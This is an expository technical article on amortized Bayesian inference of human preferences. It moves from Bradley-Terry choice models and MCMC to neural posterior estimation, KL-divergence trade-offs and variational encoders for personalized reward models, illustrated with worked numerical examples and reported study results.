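# Amortized inference of human preferences with trained networks and in-context learners

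## Inferring what a person wants from their choices

Preference inference estimates how much a person values different features of the available options, based on the choices they make. A retailer may want to know how a household weighs price against brand, and a robot's designer may want to know which of two ways of carrying a cup its owner prefers. Only the choices are observable, so the values must be inferred from them. This is difficult because people do not choose with perfect consistency, and a handful of choices usually fits many different sets of values.

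Bayesian methods represent what a person might value as a probability distribution and update it as the person makes choices. The older approach runs a new computation for each person. The newer approach, amortized inference, trains a neural network in advance on the choices of many people, simulated or real. The trained network can then estimate any person's values from their choices in a single pass.

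### From values to choices

A list of numbers, x, describes the features of each option. The reward parameters θ are a list of weights, one for each feature, that represent how much a given person values those features. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives θ·x, the value of the option to that person. Economists call this number utility, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, call it reward. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this linear form to learn which robot movements a person prefers.

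A choice model then states how probable each choice is for a person with a given θ. For two options the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(θ · (x(A) − x(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two options are worth the same to the person, the difference is 0 and the probability of choosing A is 0.5. A difference of 2 in favor of A gives 0.881, and a difference of 2 against it gives 0.119. With more than two options the multinomial logit model takes over:

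P(choose j) = exp(θ · x(j)) / Σₖ exp(θ · x(k))

With two options this formula reduces to the first one. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) classify both as random utility models, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility after random noise is added to each utility. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, produces the logit formulas, and Gaussian noise produces a similar model called probit. The original Bradley-Terry model gave each object its own score. The multinomial logit introduced features, which allow predictions about options nobody has compared yet.

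In these formulas, doubling every weight in θ makes a person's choices more predictable, so the model cannot distinguish someone who cares twice as much from someone who answers with half the noise. Most of the literature also assumes that a person attends to every feature when answering. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) drops this assumption and gives each feature in each question its own coefficient for how strongly it influences the answer.

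### Prior, posterior and the next choice

Bayesian inference needs one more ingredient, the prior: a distribution over θ that stands for what one assumes before seeing any of the person's choices. Bayes' rule combines it with the choice model to give the posterior, the distribution over θ after taking the choices into account:

p(θ | choices) = p(θ) × P(choice 1 | θ) × P(choice 2 | θ) × … / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible θ, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the choice probabilities assumes that, once θ is fixed, one choice has no influence on the next.

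In a small example of the full calculation, dishes differ in one feature, spiciness, and dish A is always one unit spicier than dish B. Users come in three equally common types, with θ = −2 (dislikes spice), θ = 0 (does not care), and θ = 2 (likes spice). A new user chooses A twice.

| θ | Prior | P(choose A) | P(choose A twice) | Prior × P(A twice) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
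| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.259 | 0.746 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 0.347, and dividing each entry by Z gives the posterior. After two choices, the user is almost certainly not a spice-hater, but there is still about a one in four chance that they do not care and picked A twice by luck.

Often the aim is to predict the next choice, and θ is only a means to it. The posterior predictive is the probability of that choice averaged over the posterior:

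0.014 × 0.119 + 0.240 × 0.5 + 0.746 × 0.881 = 0.779

Using only the most probable type would have given 0.881, which is too confident after two observations. The predictive probability was 0.5 before any choice and 0.693 after the first.

The posterior contains more information than this one prediction. If the user had chosen A and then B, the posterior would be 0.228, 0.543 and 0.228, making the indifferent type the most probable, and the predictive probability would return to 0.5. This user would get the same forecast as a new user, 0.5 for this pair of dishes and for any other, but the next choice would change their forecasts by different amounts. Choosing A would raise the forecast to 0.693 for the new user but only to 0.632 for the user who had answered inconsistently, because that user is more likely to be indifferent.

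The prior in the example came from counting types in a population, and a prior for real data can also describe a population. Braun and McAuliffe (2008), in *Variational inference for large-scale models of discrete choice*, use a multinomial logit in which each shopper has their own θ, drawn from a normal distribution that describes how tastes vary across shoppers. The method estimates the mean and covariance of that distribution from everyone's purchases. The estimate of one shopper's θ therefore depends partly on what the others bought, especially for a shopper with few recorded purchases.

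### When the possibilities are too many to list

Three types need only three multiplications and a sum, but the calculation grows quickly as θ gets more entries. With three possible values for each of 25 features, there are 3²⁵ combinations, about 850 billion, and a finer grid adds more. If the weights can take any value, the sum Z becomes an integral, and Braun and McAuliffe's integral has no closed form.

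Some problems have far more possible values of θ. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a player build a house in a game modeled on Minecraft, without knowing which house the player has in mind. θ is the finished house, a grid of blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Earlier studies of such assistants had fewer than 20 possible goals, few enough to list.

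Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to avoid listing every possible θ. It moves through the space of possible θ, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited values can be used to approximate the posterior. In the simplest version, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, each step starts from the current θ and proposes another at random. The algorithm scores both by multiplying the prior by the choice probabilities. If the proposed θ scores higher, the algorithm moves there. If it scores lower, the algorithm moves with probability equal to the proposed score divided by the current one, and otherwise stays. This rule applies when proposals are equally likely in either direction. Because only the ratio of the scores matters, Z cancels and the algorithm never has to compute it.

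In the example with two choices of A, a chain at θ = 0 always accepts a move to θ = 2. A chain at θ = 2 accepts a move to θ = 0 with probability 0.083 / 0.259, or about 0.32, and a move to θ = −2 with probability about 0.02. Over a long run, the chain spends roughly three quarters of its steps at θ = 2, which matches the posterior probability in the table. The predictive probability of A is the average probability of choosing A over the values of θ the chain visits, counting each value once for every step spent there.

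Markov chain Monte Carlo is general but takes many steps. The early steps depend on where the chain started, so researchers discard them as burn-in. Neighboring steps are similar, so researchers often keep only a regularly spaced subset. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) does both when sampling one user's preference vector, and starts each new chain at the previous estimate to shorten the burn-in. Most large proposed jumps are rejected, but small ones barely move the chain. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo variant uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant points that still have a good chance of being accepted.

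Braun and McAuliffe timed MCMC on simulated shoppers with 25 choices each. For 25,000 shoppers, 12 products and 10 features, it needed about two days on a 2008 workstation, or some seven seconds per shopper. They extrapolated this figure from a shorter run because the machine ran out of memory. That speed is tolerable for a market study that runs once, but less tolerable when a person is waiting, as in active preference learning, where a program chooses each question based on the answers so far and needs an updated posterior after every answer. *Batch Active Learning* samples with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm and calls the one-question-at-a-time procedure inefficient because every question requires a new run of the sampler. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares its faster method with an MCMC baseline. The two learned preferences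 about equally well, but the baseline took much longer to compute each posterior and had to store every past question.

### Choices that hide a planning problem

People also reveal preferences by what they do over time, as when a driver picks a route. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from such behavior. Its usual choice model treats every action as a choice among the actions available at that moment and has the multinomial logit form again:

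P(action a in state s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Here the sum runs over all available actions a′, β sets how consistently the person acts, and Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and then acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Calculating Q* takes a lot of computation. For example, to find the probability that a driver who hates tolls would turn left at a junction, one must first work out that driver's best onward route from each possible turn.

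A sampler in the space of rewards therefore has to solve a planning problem for every θ it proposes. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this may mean thousands of planning problems for one set of demonstrations, and they avoid it by running the calculation backwards. Their sampler proposes values of Q* directly and reads off the reward that would produce them:

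R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next state)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Going from Q* to the reward is simple arithmetic, while going from the reward to Q* takes a full round of planning. The trick makes each step cheap, but it leaves the number of steps as it was, and the chain still starts afresh when the data change. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this sampler in one of its settings and an older one in another, and in both it runs the chain from scratch each time a new demonstration arrives, for between 300 and 1,100 steps.

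The difficulty remained as of August 2026. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) write in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that MCMC can sample the true posterior over rewards but handles many dimensions poorly. They also describe an earlier attempt by other researchers to do the planning in advance, by solving the problem for a range of reward functions and learning how rewards relate to behavior. They judge that this works only for very small problems, but amortized inference relies on the same idea of doing the heavy computation before the data arrive.

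### Paying once

The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many periods. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortized inference as using earlier solutions, or other computation done in advance, to solve later inference problems faster. In practice, this nearly always means using a neural network, called the inference network, that maps a person's choices to an approximate posterior or to a prediction of the next choice.

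The three-type example needs no network. The posterior depends only on how many times the user has chosen each option, so one could compute it once for every pair of counts up to, say, 50 and list the results in a table. For any user with two As and no Bs, one would then look up the row 0.014, 0.240, 0.746. This is a simple form of amortized inference. When the options differ from question to question and θ has many entries, there are too many possible histories to list. The network replaces the table with a learned function, which must produce sensible outputs for histories that did not appear in training.

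Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, distinguish the two kinds of method by what they optimize. An iterative method searches for the best approximate posterior for one data set, and repeats the search for each new one. An amortized method searches once, for the weights of a function that does well on average over a collection of data sets. Variational inference, which Braun and McAuliffe prefer to MCMC, is faster but not amortized. It fits a bell-shaped approximation to each shopper's posterior, which cut the computing time from two days to about an hour. But it fits a separate mean and covariance for each of the 25,000 shoppers, and a new shopper would need a new fit. An inference network would output that mean and covariance directly from the shopper's purchases.

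If a sampler takes time s per person and a network takes time C to train and n per person afterwards, the network takes less total time once the number of people exceeds C / (s − n). *Amortized Inference with User Simulations* (Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee, 2023) reports training and inference times for a model of how people search a computer menu. The model's parameters are traits such as how long the eye rests on an item, not preferences, but the same formula applies. Simulating 67 million menu searches took 1.5 hours, and training the network on them took about 10 hours. Inference then took about 10 milliseconds per user. An earlier study took 37 hours to fit the same model once, to the whole group's pooled data, by repeatedly simulating behavior until it resembled the data.

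Amortization accounts for only part of the drop from 37 hours to 10 milliseconds. Moon and colleagues report that a better simulator had already cut fitting time with the older method from days to an hour or two, and that the full preparation for their own method takes one to two days. If the older method takes 1.5 hours per person, a figure they cite from a study of 211 people, the network starts to save time overall somewhere between the 16th and the 32nd user. It would take longer than the older method for a laboratory experiment with a dozen participants, but it may be the only practical choice for a service that has a million users or must answer while the user is looking at the screen.

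Inference with a trained network takes little computation, but its reliability depends on the training data. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes trained networks as able to return a posterior for any data set compatible with the model behind the training data. A sampler evaluates the prior and the choice model afresh for each person, whereas a network relies on what it learned from its training population. Evidence is therefore needed to show how far the network's answers can be trusted for somebody unlike that population.

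### One function for everybody, or one model for each user

Two more familiar techniques also learn preferences with neural networks, and neither is amortized inference in the sense used here.

An ordinary reward model learns a single function from options to scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method for training chat assistants, developers collect comparisons from many annotators, fit one reward model to all of them, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, and train the assistant to produce responses that score well. The reward model's input includes the response but nothing about the user. The three types of diner choose A half the time overall, so a reward model fitted to their choices would give both dishes the same score and predict a 0.5 probability of choosing A for every user, even one who has just chosen A twice. An inference network takes that user's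 choices as input and should predict a probability close to 0.779.

Laidlaw and colleagues draw a similar contrast with their house-building assistant. They object that training on human feedback gives an assistant no incentive to stay uncertain about what its user wants, or to ask. Their own network takes the history of play as input and outputs, for each of the 1,100 positions in the grid, a probability for every type of block. Predicting each block separately lets the network handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses without assigning a probability to each one. However, the output does not record which blocks belong together, for instance that the walls will be either all brick or all wood.

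The other technique trains a separate model for each user. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to each user's comparisons and stores the results as a bank of models. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) trains one small network per person on preferences between recipes. Fine-tuning a shared model on each user's data also belongs here, since it produces different weights for each user. These methods capture individual taste, but each new user requires a training run and a stored set of weights, and a model trained only on one person has no information about what other people prefer. In the spice example, the value of θ that makes two choices of A most probable is infinite, so the fitted model would predict A with certainty. Practitioners prevent this by penalizing large weights, stopping training early or starting from a shared model, all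 of which act as a rough prior. An inference network keeps the same weights for every user and gets its prior from the people it was trained on.

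## Networks trained on simulated choosers to output a posterior

Training an inference network takes many examples of people's choices together with the θ behind them. Nobody can observe a real person's θ, but a simulation starts from a θ that the programmer can record. Neural posterior estimation makes use of this by repeating four steps:

1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Present options to a simulated user with that θ, and draw the user's choices from the choice model.
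3. Feed the choices to the network, which outputs a distribution over θ, written q(θ | choices).
4. Look up the probability that q gives to the θ from step 1, and adjust the network's weights to raise its logarithm.

Over many repetitions, training lowers the loss, the average of −log q(θ | choices), as far as the network allows. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for this kind of training. The training needs only a program that can simulate choices, whereas MCMC needs a way to calculate their probability, which complex models of behavior often lack.

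### Inference as counting

Suppose 10,000 simulated users, split equally among the types in the three-type example, each choose twice between dishes A and B. About 47 spice-haters, 833 indifferent users and 2,586 spice-lovers choose A both times. The three types' shares of these 3,466 users are 0.014, 0.240 and 0.746, the same posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule gave for a user who chose A twice.

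All 3,466 users give the network the same input, so it must output the same three probabilities for each of them. Outputting the shares gives an average loss of 0.620 on this group, compared with 1.099 for equal thirds and 0.875 for an overconfident output of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. The shares give the lowest possible loss, so training moves the network toward the posterior even though nobody has calculated it.

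Counting works here because thousands of simulated users have the same history. When features vary continuously from question to question, almost every history is unique and the network has to interpolate. Its output changes gradually with its input, so a simulated user who picked a dish 1.0 units spicier than the alternative also affects the answer for someone who picked a dish 1.1 units spicier. The quality of that answer depends on how many simulated users had similar histories.

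### Why the loss leads to the posterior

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an approximation q is from a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) × log( p(θ) / q(θ) )

The sum runs over all values of θ and becomes an integral if θ is continuous. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the users who chose A twice, the divergence from the exact posterior to equal thirds is 0.479, which is the loss of 1.099 minus the lowest possible loss of 0.620.

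Neural posterior estimation minimizes this divergence, averaged over all the choice histories that the simulator can produce. With E standing for an average, splitting the logarithm gives:

E[ KL ] = E[ log p(θ | choices) ] − E[ log q(θ | choices) ]

Both averages on the right run over simulated histories and, for each history, over values of θ drawn from its exact posterior. The first average does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The second seems to require draws from the exact posterior, which is the very thing that is missing. However, the same pairs of θ and choices can come about in two ways:

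p(choices) × p(θ | choices) = p(θ) × p(choices | θ)

The left side corresponds to drawing a history and then drawing θ from the posterior given that history, while the right side corresponds to drawing θ from the prior and then simulating choices. Both procedures produce any given pair of θ and history with the same probability, so the average can run over simulated pairs, and minimizing the expected divergence is the same as minimizing the loss from step 4.

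Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, stress that this exchange is valid only when the training choices come from the assumed prior and choice model. A retailer's purchase records would not meet this condition, and they also lack the shoppers' θ.

Kühmichel and colleagues' library can also train networks with a different loss to output a single estimate, such as the posterior mean, which minimizes the squared error. For a user who chose A twice, the posterior mean would be θ = 1.46, a value that none of the three types has.

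### Networks that ignore the order of choices

Bayes' rule multiplies the choice probabilities together, so the exact posterior is the same whatever order the choices come in. A network that reads choices one after another, such as a gated recurrent unit (GRU), has to learn this from examples. Other designs build it in. The simplest, called DeepSets, combines two small networks, φ and ρ:

output = ρ( φ(choice 1) + φ(choice 2) + … )

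It applies φ to each choice separately, adds up the results and passes the sum to ρ. In the three-type example, φ could turn A into (1, 0) and B into (0, 1). The sum would contain the two counts, which are all the posterior depends on. Some versions average instead. The average is the same for two choices of A as for twenty, so those versions need the number of choices as an extra input.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also ignores the order of the choices if its input contains no information about position. Its attention layers compare each choice with all the others before combining them, whereas DeepSets processes each choice separately and then sums the results.

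### The shape of the output

If θ has only a few possible values, the network can output a probability for each. For continuous weights, it outputs the parameters of a distribution. The simplest choice is a diagonal Gaussian, which has a mean and a variance for each weight but no correlations between weights. This can be too simple for preference data. If the spicier dish in every question is also the more expensive one, a user's choices provide information about the combined effect of spiciness and price but little about either weight alone. The exact posterior is then a long, narrow ridge on which a higher value of one weight goes with a lower value of the other. A diagonal Gaussian cannot represent this correlation, so it covers either a short piece of the ridge or a wide area around it.

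A normalizing flow is more flexible. It draws random noise z from a standard normal distribution and turns it into θ through a series of reversible steps, whose settings depend on the person's choices. Running the steps backward from a given θ recovers z and therefore the density:

log q(θ | choices) = log N(z; 0, I) + log |det ∂z/∂θ|

N(z; 0, I) is the standard normal density, and the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around θ. With enough steps, a flow can produce ridges and multiple peaks. Moon and colleagues use five steps in their studies of computer users and draw 1,000 values of θ for each person.

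### What happens when the posterior has two peaks

With a Bradley-Terry choice model and a normal prior, the posterior always has a single peak. A second peak can appear if the prior contains distinct groups of people or if the data don't show the direction of a preference. For example, a record might show that a user ordered the same dish twice but not which dish it was. In the three-type example, the posterior would then be 0.380, 0.240 and 0.380, with the spice-haters and spice-lovers tied.

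KL divergence is not symmetric. Neural posterior estimation uses the forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to values of θ that are plausible under p. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), becomes very large if q gives substantial probability to values that are implausible under p. For example, the exact posterior might have two equal peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the network can output only a single bell curve.

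| Bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Covers both peaks (mean 0, standard deviation 2.06) | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Covers one peak (mean 2, standard deviation 0.5) | 15.3 | 0.69 |

Minimizing forward KL selects the wide curve, which is highest at θ = 0, where the exact posterior is close to zero. A program using this curve would often treat the user as indifferent. Minimizing reverse KL selects the narrow curve, which misses half the posterior, so a program using it would treat it as certain that the user likes spice and would have no reason to ask.

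The two directions also need different training data. Training with reverse KL draws θ from the network's own output and minimizes the average of

log q(θ | choices) − log p(θ) − log p(choices | θ)

The normalizing sum Z adds only a constant to the divergence. Minimizing the divergence requires formulas for the prior and the choice model, but the choices can come from anywhere, including real people whose θ is unknown. Braun and McAuliffe's variational method minimizes the same divergence separately for each shopper.

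### How the designs compare

Mittal and colleagues tested both divergences with GRUs, DeepSets and transformers that output either diagonal Gaussians or flows. None of their tasks involved people's choices. The closest was linear classification, in which a weighted sum of features determines the probability of each of two labels, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Their baselines were the prior, a single best-fitting θ, and two MCMC methods, Hamiltonian and Langevin Monte Carlo. The results below are for 100 features. Accuracy is the share of new labels predicted correctly using values of θ drawn from each distribution. Distance is a squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

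| Source of θ | Accuracy | Distance to Langevin samples |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 62.1% | – |
| Langevin Monte Carlo | 65.1% | – |
| Transformer, forward KL, Gaussian | 63.0% | 14.7 |
| Transformer, forward KL, flow | 64.3% | 14.7 |
| Transformer, reverse KL, Gaussian | 68.2% | 12.8 |
| Transformer, reverse KL, flow | 68.7% | 13.6 |
| Single best-fitting θ | 70.3% | – |

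The reverse-KL networks are more accurate than both samplers, but their posteriors are not necessarily better. The accuracy figure is an average over individual draws of θ, so a distribution concentrated near the best-fitting value scores well even if the exact posterior is wider.

The distances are a more direct test, and the networks do less well on it. Even the closest network, a GRU trained with reverse KL, had a distance of 12.3, only about a quarter less than the prior's. Mittal and colleagues call this measure a crude proxy because MCMC is guaranteed to reach the exact posterior only in the long run. The gap in accuracy between the two samplers suggests that at least one had not reached it. In a much easier task, estimating the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, the exact posterior has a formula, and the reverse-KL networks had a divergence of at most 0.035 from it, compared with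 44 for the prior.

Building order-invariance into a network did not guarantee good results. In linear classification with forward KL and a Gaussian output, the order-invariant DeepSets stayed at 50.0% accuracy, while the GRU, which is sensitive to order, reached 59.7%. The DeepSets output was as far from the Langevin samples as the prior was, so the network had apparently learned to return the prior for every data set. Mittal and colleagues suspect that adding up the examples in a fixed way is too restrictive. Transformers were usually the most accurate of the three designs.

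The effect of multiple peaks in the posterior was clear in a task where the network had to infer the centers of two clusters of points. Swapping the centers' labels doesn't change the data, so every solution has an equally good one with the labels swapped. With transformers in five dimensions, forward KL and a Gaussian output gave a prediction error of 2.50, compared with 0.49 for reverse KL and 0.48 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Using a flow instead of a Gaussian reduced the forward-KL error to 0.62 and came closest to the full posterior, at a distance of 1.20. The reverse-KL networks stayed at a distance of about 3.0 even with a flow, because they settled on one of the two solutions. One solution is enough to predict new points, but a program that chooses its next question based on its remaining uncertainty needs both.

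Mittal and colleagues also trained single networks to handle problems with different numbers of features by setting the unused features to zero. With reverse KL and a Gaussian output, a transformer trained this way still reached 67.7% on linear classification with 100 features. Such a network would be convenient for preference inference, where some products have more features than others.

### Amortizing the posterior, the likelihood or the decision-maker

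The networks described so far perform the whole inference and output a posterior. Researchers also use "amortized" for networks that replace only one computationally intensive part of the calculation, while a sampler does the rest.

| What the network computes | Input | Work left for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior over θ | The person's choices | One pass through the network |
| Choice probabilities (the likelihood) | Values of the options and the noise assumed under θ | Sampling or optimization |
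| The decision-maker's best action | θ and what the person perceives | Sampling |

Moon and colleagues published an early application of the first kind to human behavior. Besides menu search, they studied 20 people who each made 600 attempts to click on a moving target. The network took the cursor's path in every attempt as input and inferred traits such as the noise in a person's vision. Inference for all 20 took 2.5 seconds, compared with 30 hours for an earlier method based on repeated simulation, but generating the training data and training the network had taken about 37 hours. In another study, a network inferred the typing traits of 1,057 phone users in 20 seconds.

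The clicking study also shows why tests on simulated users are not enough. The network's estimates explained 94% of the variation in visual noise among simulated users, but only 23% among the real participants, whose visual noise had been measured in separate experiments. The earlier method explained 50% among the same participants. The two methods did about equally well on the precision of a person's internal clock, at 61% and 62%. Only the network had any success with noise in hand movements, at 37%. A simulator that leaves out some of what people do would lower both methods' scores, so these figures do not isolate the error from amortization.

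Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, measured that error more directly by comparing a network's output with exact posteriors. Their simulated planners click on a tree to reveal hidden rewards, then choose a path. Each click reduces their total reward. The network infers how many steps ahead the planner looks (one, two or three) and how many revealed values it remembers (two or five). There are only six combinations, so the exact posterior can be computed for every simulated data set. The network is trained mainly to reproduce this posterior and partly to predict the true combination.

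In the spice example, this would mean training on the full posterior for every user who chose A twice, instead of on that user's own type. The best possible output is the same, but the training signal is less noisy. The order of clicks matters because the planner forgets older values, so the network processes each sequence in order before pooling them.

In the most informative of four trees, the exact posterior gave the true combination an average probability of 0.784. The network gave it 0.436, compared with 0.167 expected by chance. A second output of the network correctly ranked all four trees by how informative they would be, but ranking them by size would have worked as well. The small training set may explain part of the gap between the network and the exact posterior. In one series of tests, increasing the training set from 240 to 960 simulated data sets raised the share of correctly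 identified combinations from 34% to 41%. Moon and colleagues trained on 262,000 simulated users. Dubey and colleagues describe the computational savings in terms of how the number of operations grows and do not give running times.

A network can also stand in for the person making the decisions. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, consider tasks such as throwing a beanbag at a target. The thrower sees the distance imprecisely, combines this impression with expectations about where targets usually are, and aims to minimize an expected cost. That cost may include effort, or may be higher for overshooting than for falling short. Most cost functions give no formula for the best aim, so a sampler would have to find it numerically for every θ it tries. The planning problem in inverse reinforcement learning poses the same difficulty.

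Straub and colleagues train a small network to output the best action for any θ and perceived distance. They use the expected cost as the loss, so they do not need to compute the best actions beforehand. A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler then infers θ for each person and calls the network whenever it needs an action.

The method was tested on 100 simulated data sets of 60 trials each, using a cost function for which the best action does have a formula. Estimates based on the network were as accurate as those based on the formula. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 values of θ for a person with 60 trials took 10 seconds.

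The sampler's full posterior also revealed an ambiguity in the model. A person who keeps falling short may dislike overshooting or may expect targets to be closer than they are, and the posterior had a ridge connecting these two explanations. In simulations of a related model with an effort cost, splitting 90 trials between two levels of visual uncertainty separated expectations from costs better than running all 90 at one level.

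*Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (Huch and Keane, 2026) uses a neural network to compute the choice probabilities. Huch and Keane want to relax the multinomial logit's assumption that the noise in each option's utility is independent. Suppose a diner is equally likely to choose a salad or a curry, and the restaurant adds a second, nearly identical curry. The logit gives each dish a probability of one third. A real diner may still choose the salad half the time, which a model can represent by letting the noise in the two curries' utilities be correlated. With three or more options, however, the probabilities in a correlated probit model have no closed form. The standard GHK simulator estimates them from random draws, and halving its error takes about four times as many draws.

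Huch and Keane's network takes the options' utilities and the covariance of the noise, and outputs the probability of each choice. They build in three properties of such models: adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive number, and relabeling the options only relabels the probabilities. The network is also trained to match the slopes of the log probabilities, because maximum likelihood and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both use them to find good values of θ.

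Huch and Keane report that, for the same amount of computation, maximum likelihood did at least as well with the network as with GHK, both in the error of the estimates and in how often confidence intervals contained the true values. They also prove that the estimates are as reliable as exact ones in large samples if the network's average error in the log-likelihood shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observed choices. This condition is hard to meet with a network trained only once, because a fixed error matters more as n grows. If the condition fails, the estimates converge to a slightly different θ and need adjusted standard errors.

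Kühmichel and colleagues call methods with a learned likelihood "not fully" amortized because every new data set still needs MCMC, but the researcher can change the prior without retraining. The network in Huch and Keane's study receives utilities, not product features, so it also works unchanged if the researcher adds a feature or changes the formula for utility. A posterior network has its prior built in. One remedy, which Kühmichel and colleagues' library supports, is to vary the prior during training and give the network the prior's width as an additional input, but this only covers priors the designer anticipated.

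## Encoders trained on real people's comparisons

A chatbot company's records show which of two answers each user preferred, but not the user's θ. The options are passages of text, so there is also no agreed list of features for θ to weigh. Neural posterior estimation therefore cannot use these records. An alternative is to learn a representation of people's tastes and the inference at the same time. Each person gets a latent vector z, whose numbers have no meaning fixed in advance. An encoder maps the person's comparisons to a distribution over z, and a decoder maps z and an option to a reward for the Bradley-Terry formula. Training the two networks together makes z represent whatever differences between people help predict their choices.

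### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of each person's comparisons D, averaged over a prior p(z), which is usually a standard normal distribution. This average is an integral with no closed form, so these methods maximize a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(D) ≥ E[ log p(D | z) ] − KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) )

E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's output, q(z | D). The first term is higher when those values make the person's actual choices probable. The second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. The right side is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

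The two sides differ by KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z | D)), where p(z | D) is the exact posterior under the current decoder. For a fixed decoder, the best possible encoder therefore outputs that posterior. This is the reverse divergence, so training does not need anyone's true θ.

In the three-type example, suppose the decoder is fixed and z is simply θ. For the user who chose A twice, three possible encoder outputs give these values:

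| Encoder output | First term | KL penalty | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (equal thirds) | −1.96 | 0 | −1.96 |
| The exact posterior | −0.58 | 0.48 | −1.06 |
| Certainty that θ = 2 | −0.25 | 1.10 | −1.35 |

The exact posterior scores highest, and its score is the logarithm of Z = 0.347.

Researchers often multiply the penalty by a weight β below 1. The best output is then the posterior for someone who made every choice 1/β times. With β = 0.5, the user who chose A twice would get probabilities of 0.0003, 0.094 and 0.906 instead of 0.014, 0.240 and 0.746. With β = 0, the best output puts all the probability on θ = 2.

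An encoder of this kind amortizes over people, whereas AVRIL, a 2021 method for inverse reinforcement learning, amortizes over states. AVRIL also trains its encoder on an evidence lower bound, but the encoder takes a state of the environment as input and outputs a distribution over the reward there. The network fits one set of demonstrations, so it must be trained again for a demonstrator with different preferences.

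### Variational Preference Learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applied the evidence lower bound to reward models. The method needs the same data as ordinary training on human feedback, plus a record of which comparisons came from the same person. For text, a language model converts each prompt and answer into a vector. A small network combines the two vectors in each comparison, and an attention layer combines the comparisons into a mean and variance for z. The decoder receives a random draw of z and the vector for a new answer.

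The method is meant for real people's comparisons, but Poddar and colleagues tested it on simulated users because they knew of no large data set of comparisons from people with diverse preferences. In one robot simulation, users wanted an agent to go to different places in a maze. A shared reward model averaged their preferences, and the agent trained on it went to the wrong place. With the encoder, the agent did about as well as one given each user's goal. In another simulation, 100 users ranked five places in a home where a robot might put a bowl, and the encoder again did much better than the shared model.

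The first of two text data sets, Pets, has two types of users, who both like birds most and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats. The second comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Each simulated user always prefers the answer that scores higher on one of these qualities. The results below are for GPT-2, except in the last row.

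| Test data | Shared reward model | Variational Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| UltraFeedback, two types, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |

For the two-type UltraFeedback test, Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the types disagree. A shared model cannot do better than about 50% on such pairs, because whatever it predicts is wrong for one of the types. The encoder only has to identify whether a user values helpfulness or honesty, and any one of the eight comparisons it receives is enough to do so if interpreted correctly. The results therefore show that an encoder can separate two sharply opposed groups, which is much easier than representing the gradual, overlapping differences among real people.

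The encoder still outperformed the shared model when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped. When half were flipped, the answers contained no information, and the two models did equally well. When all users had the same preferences, the models performed about equally well, with the encoder at 77.2% and the shared model at 77.0%.

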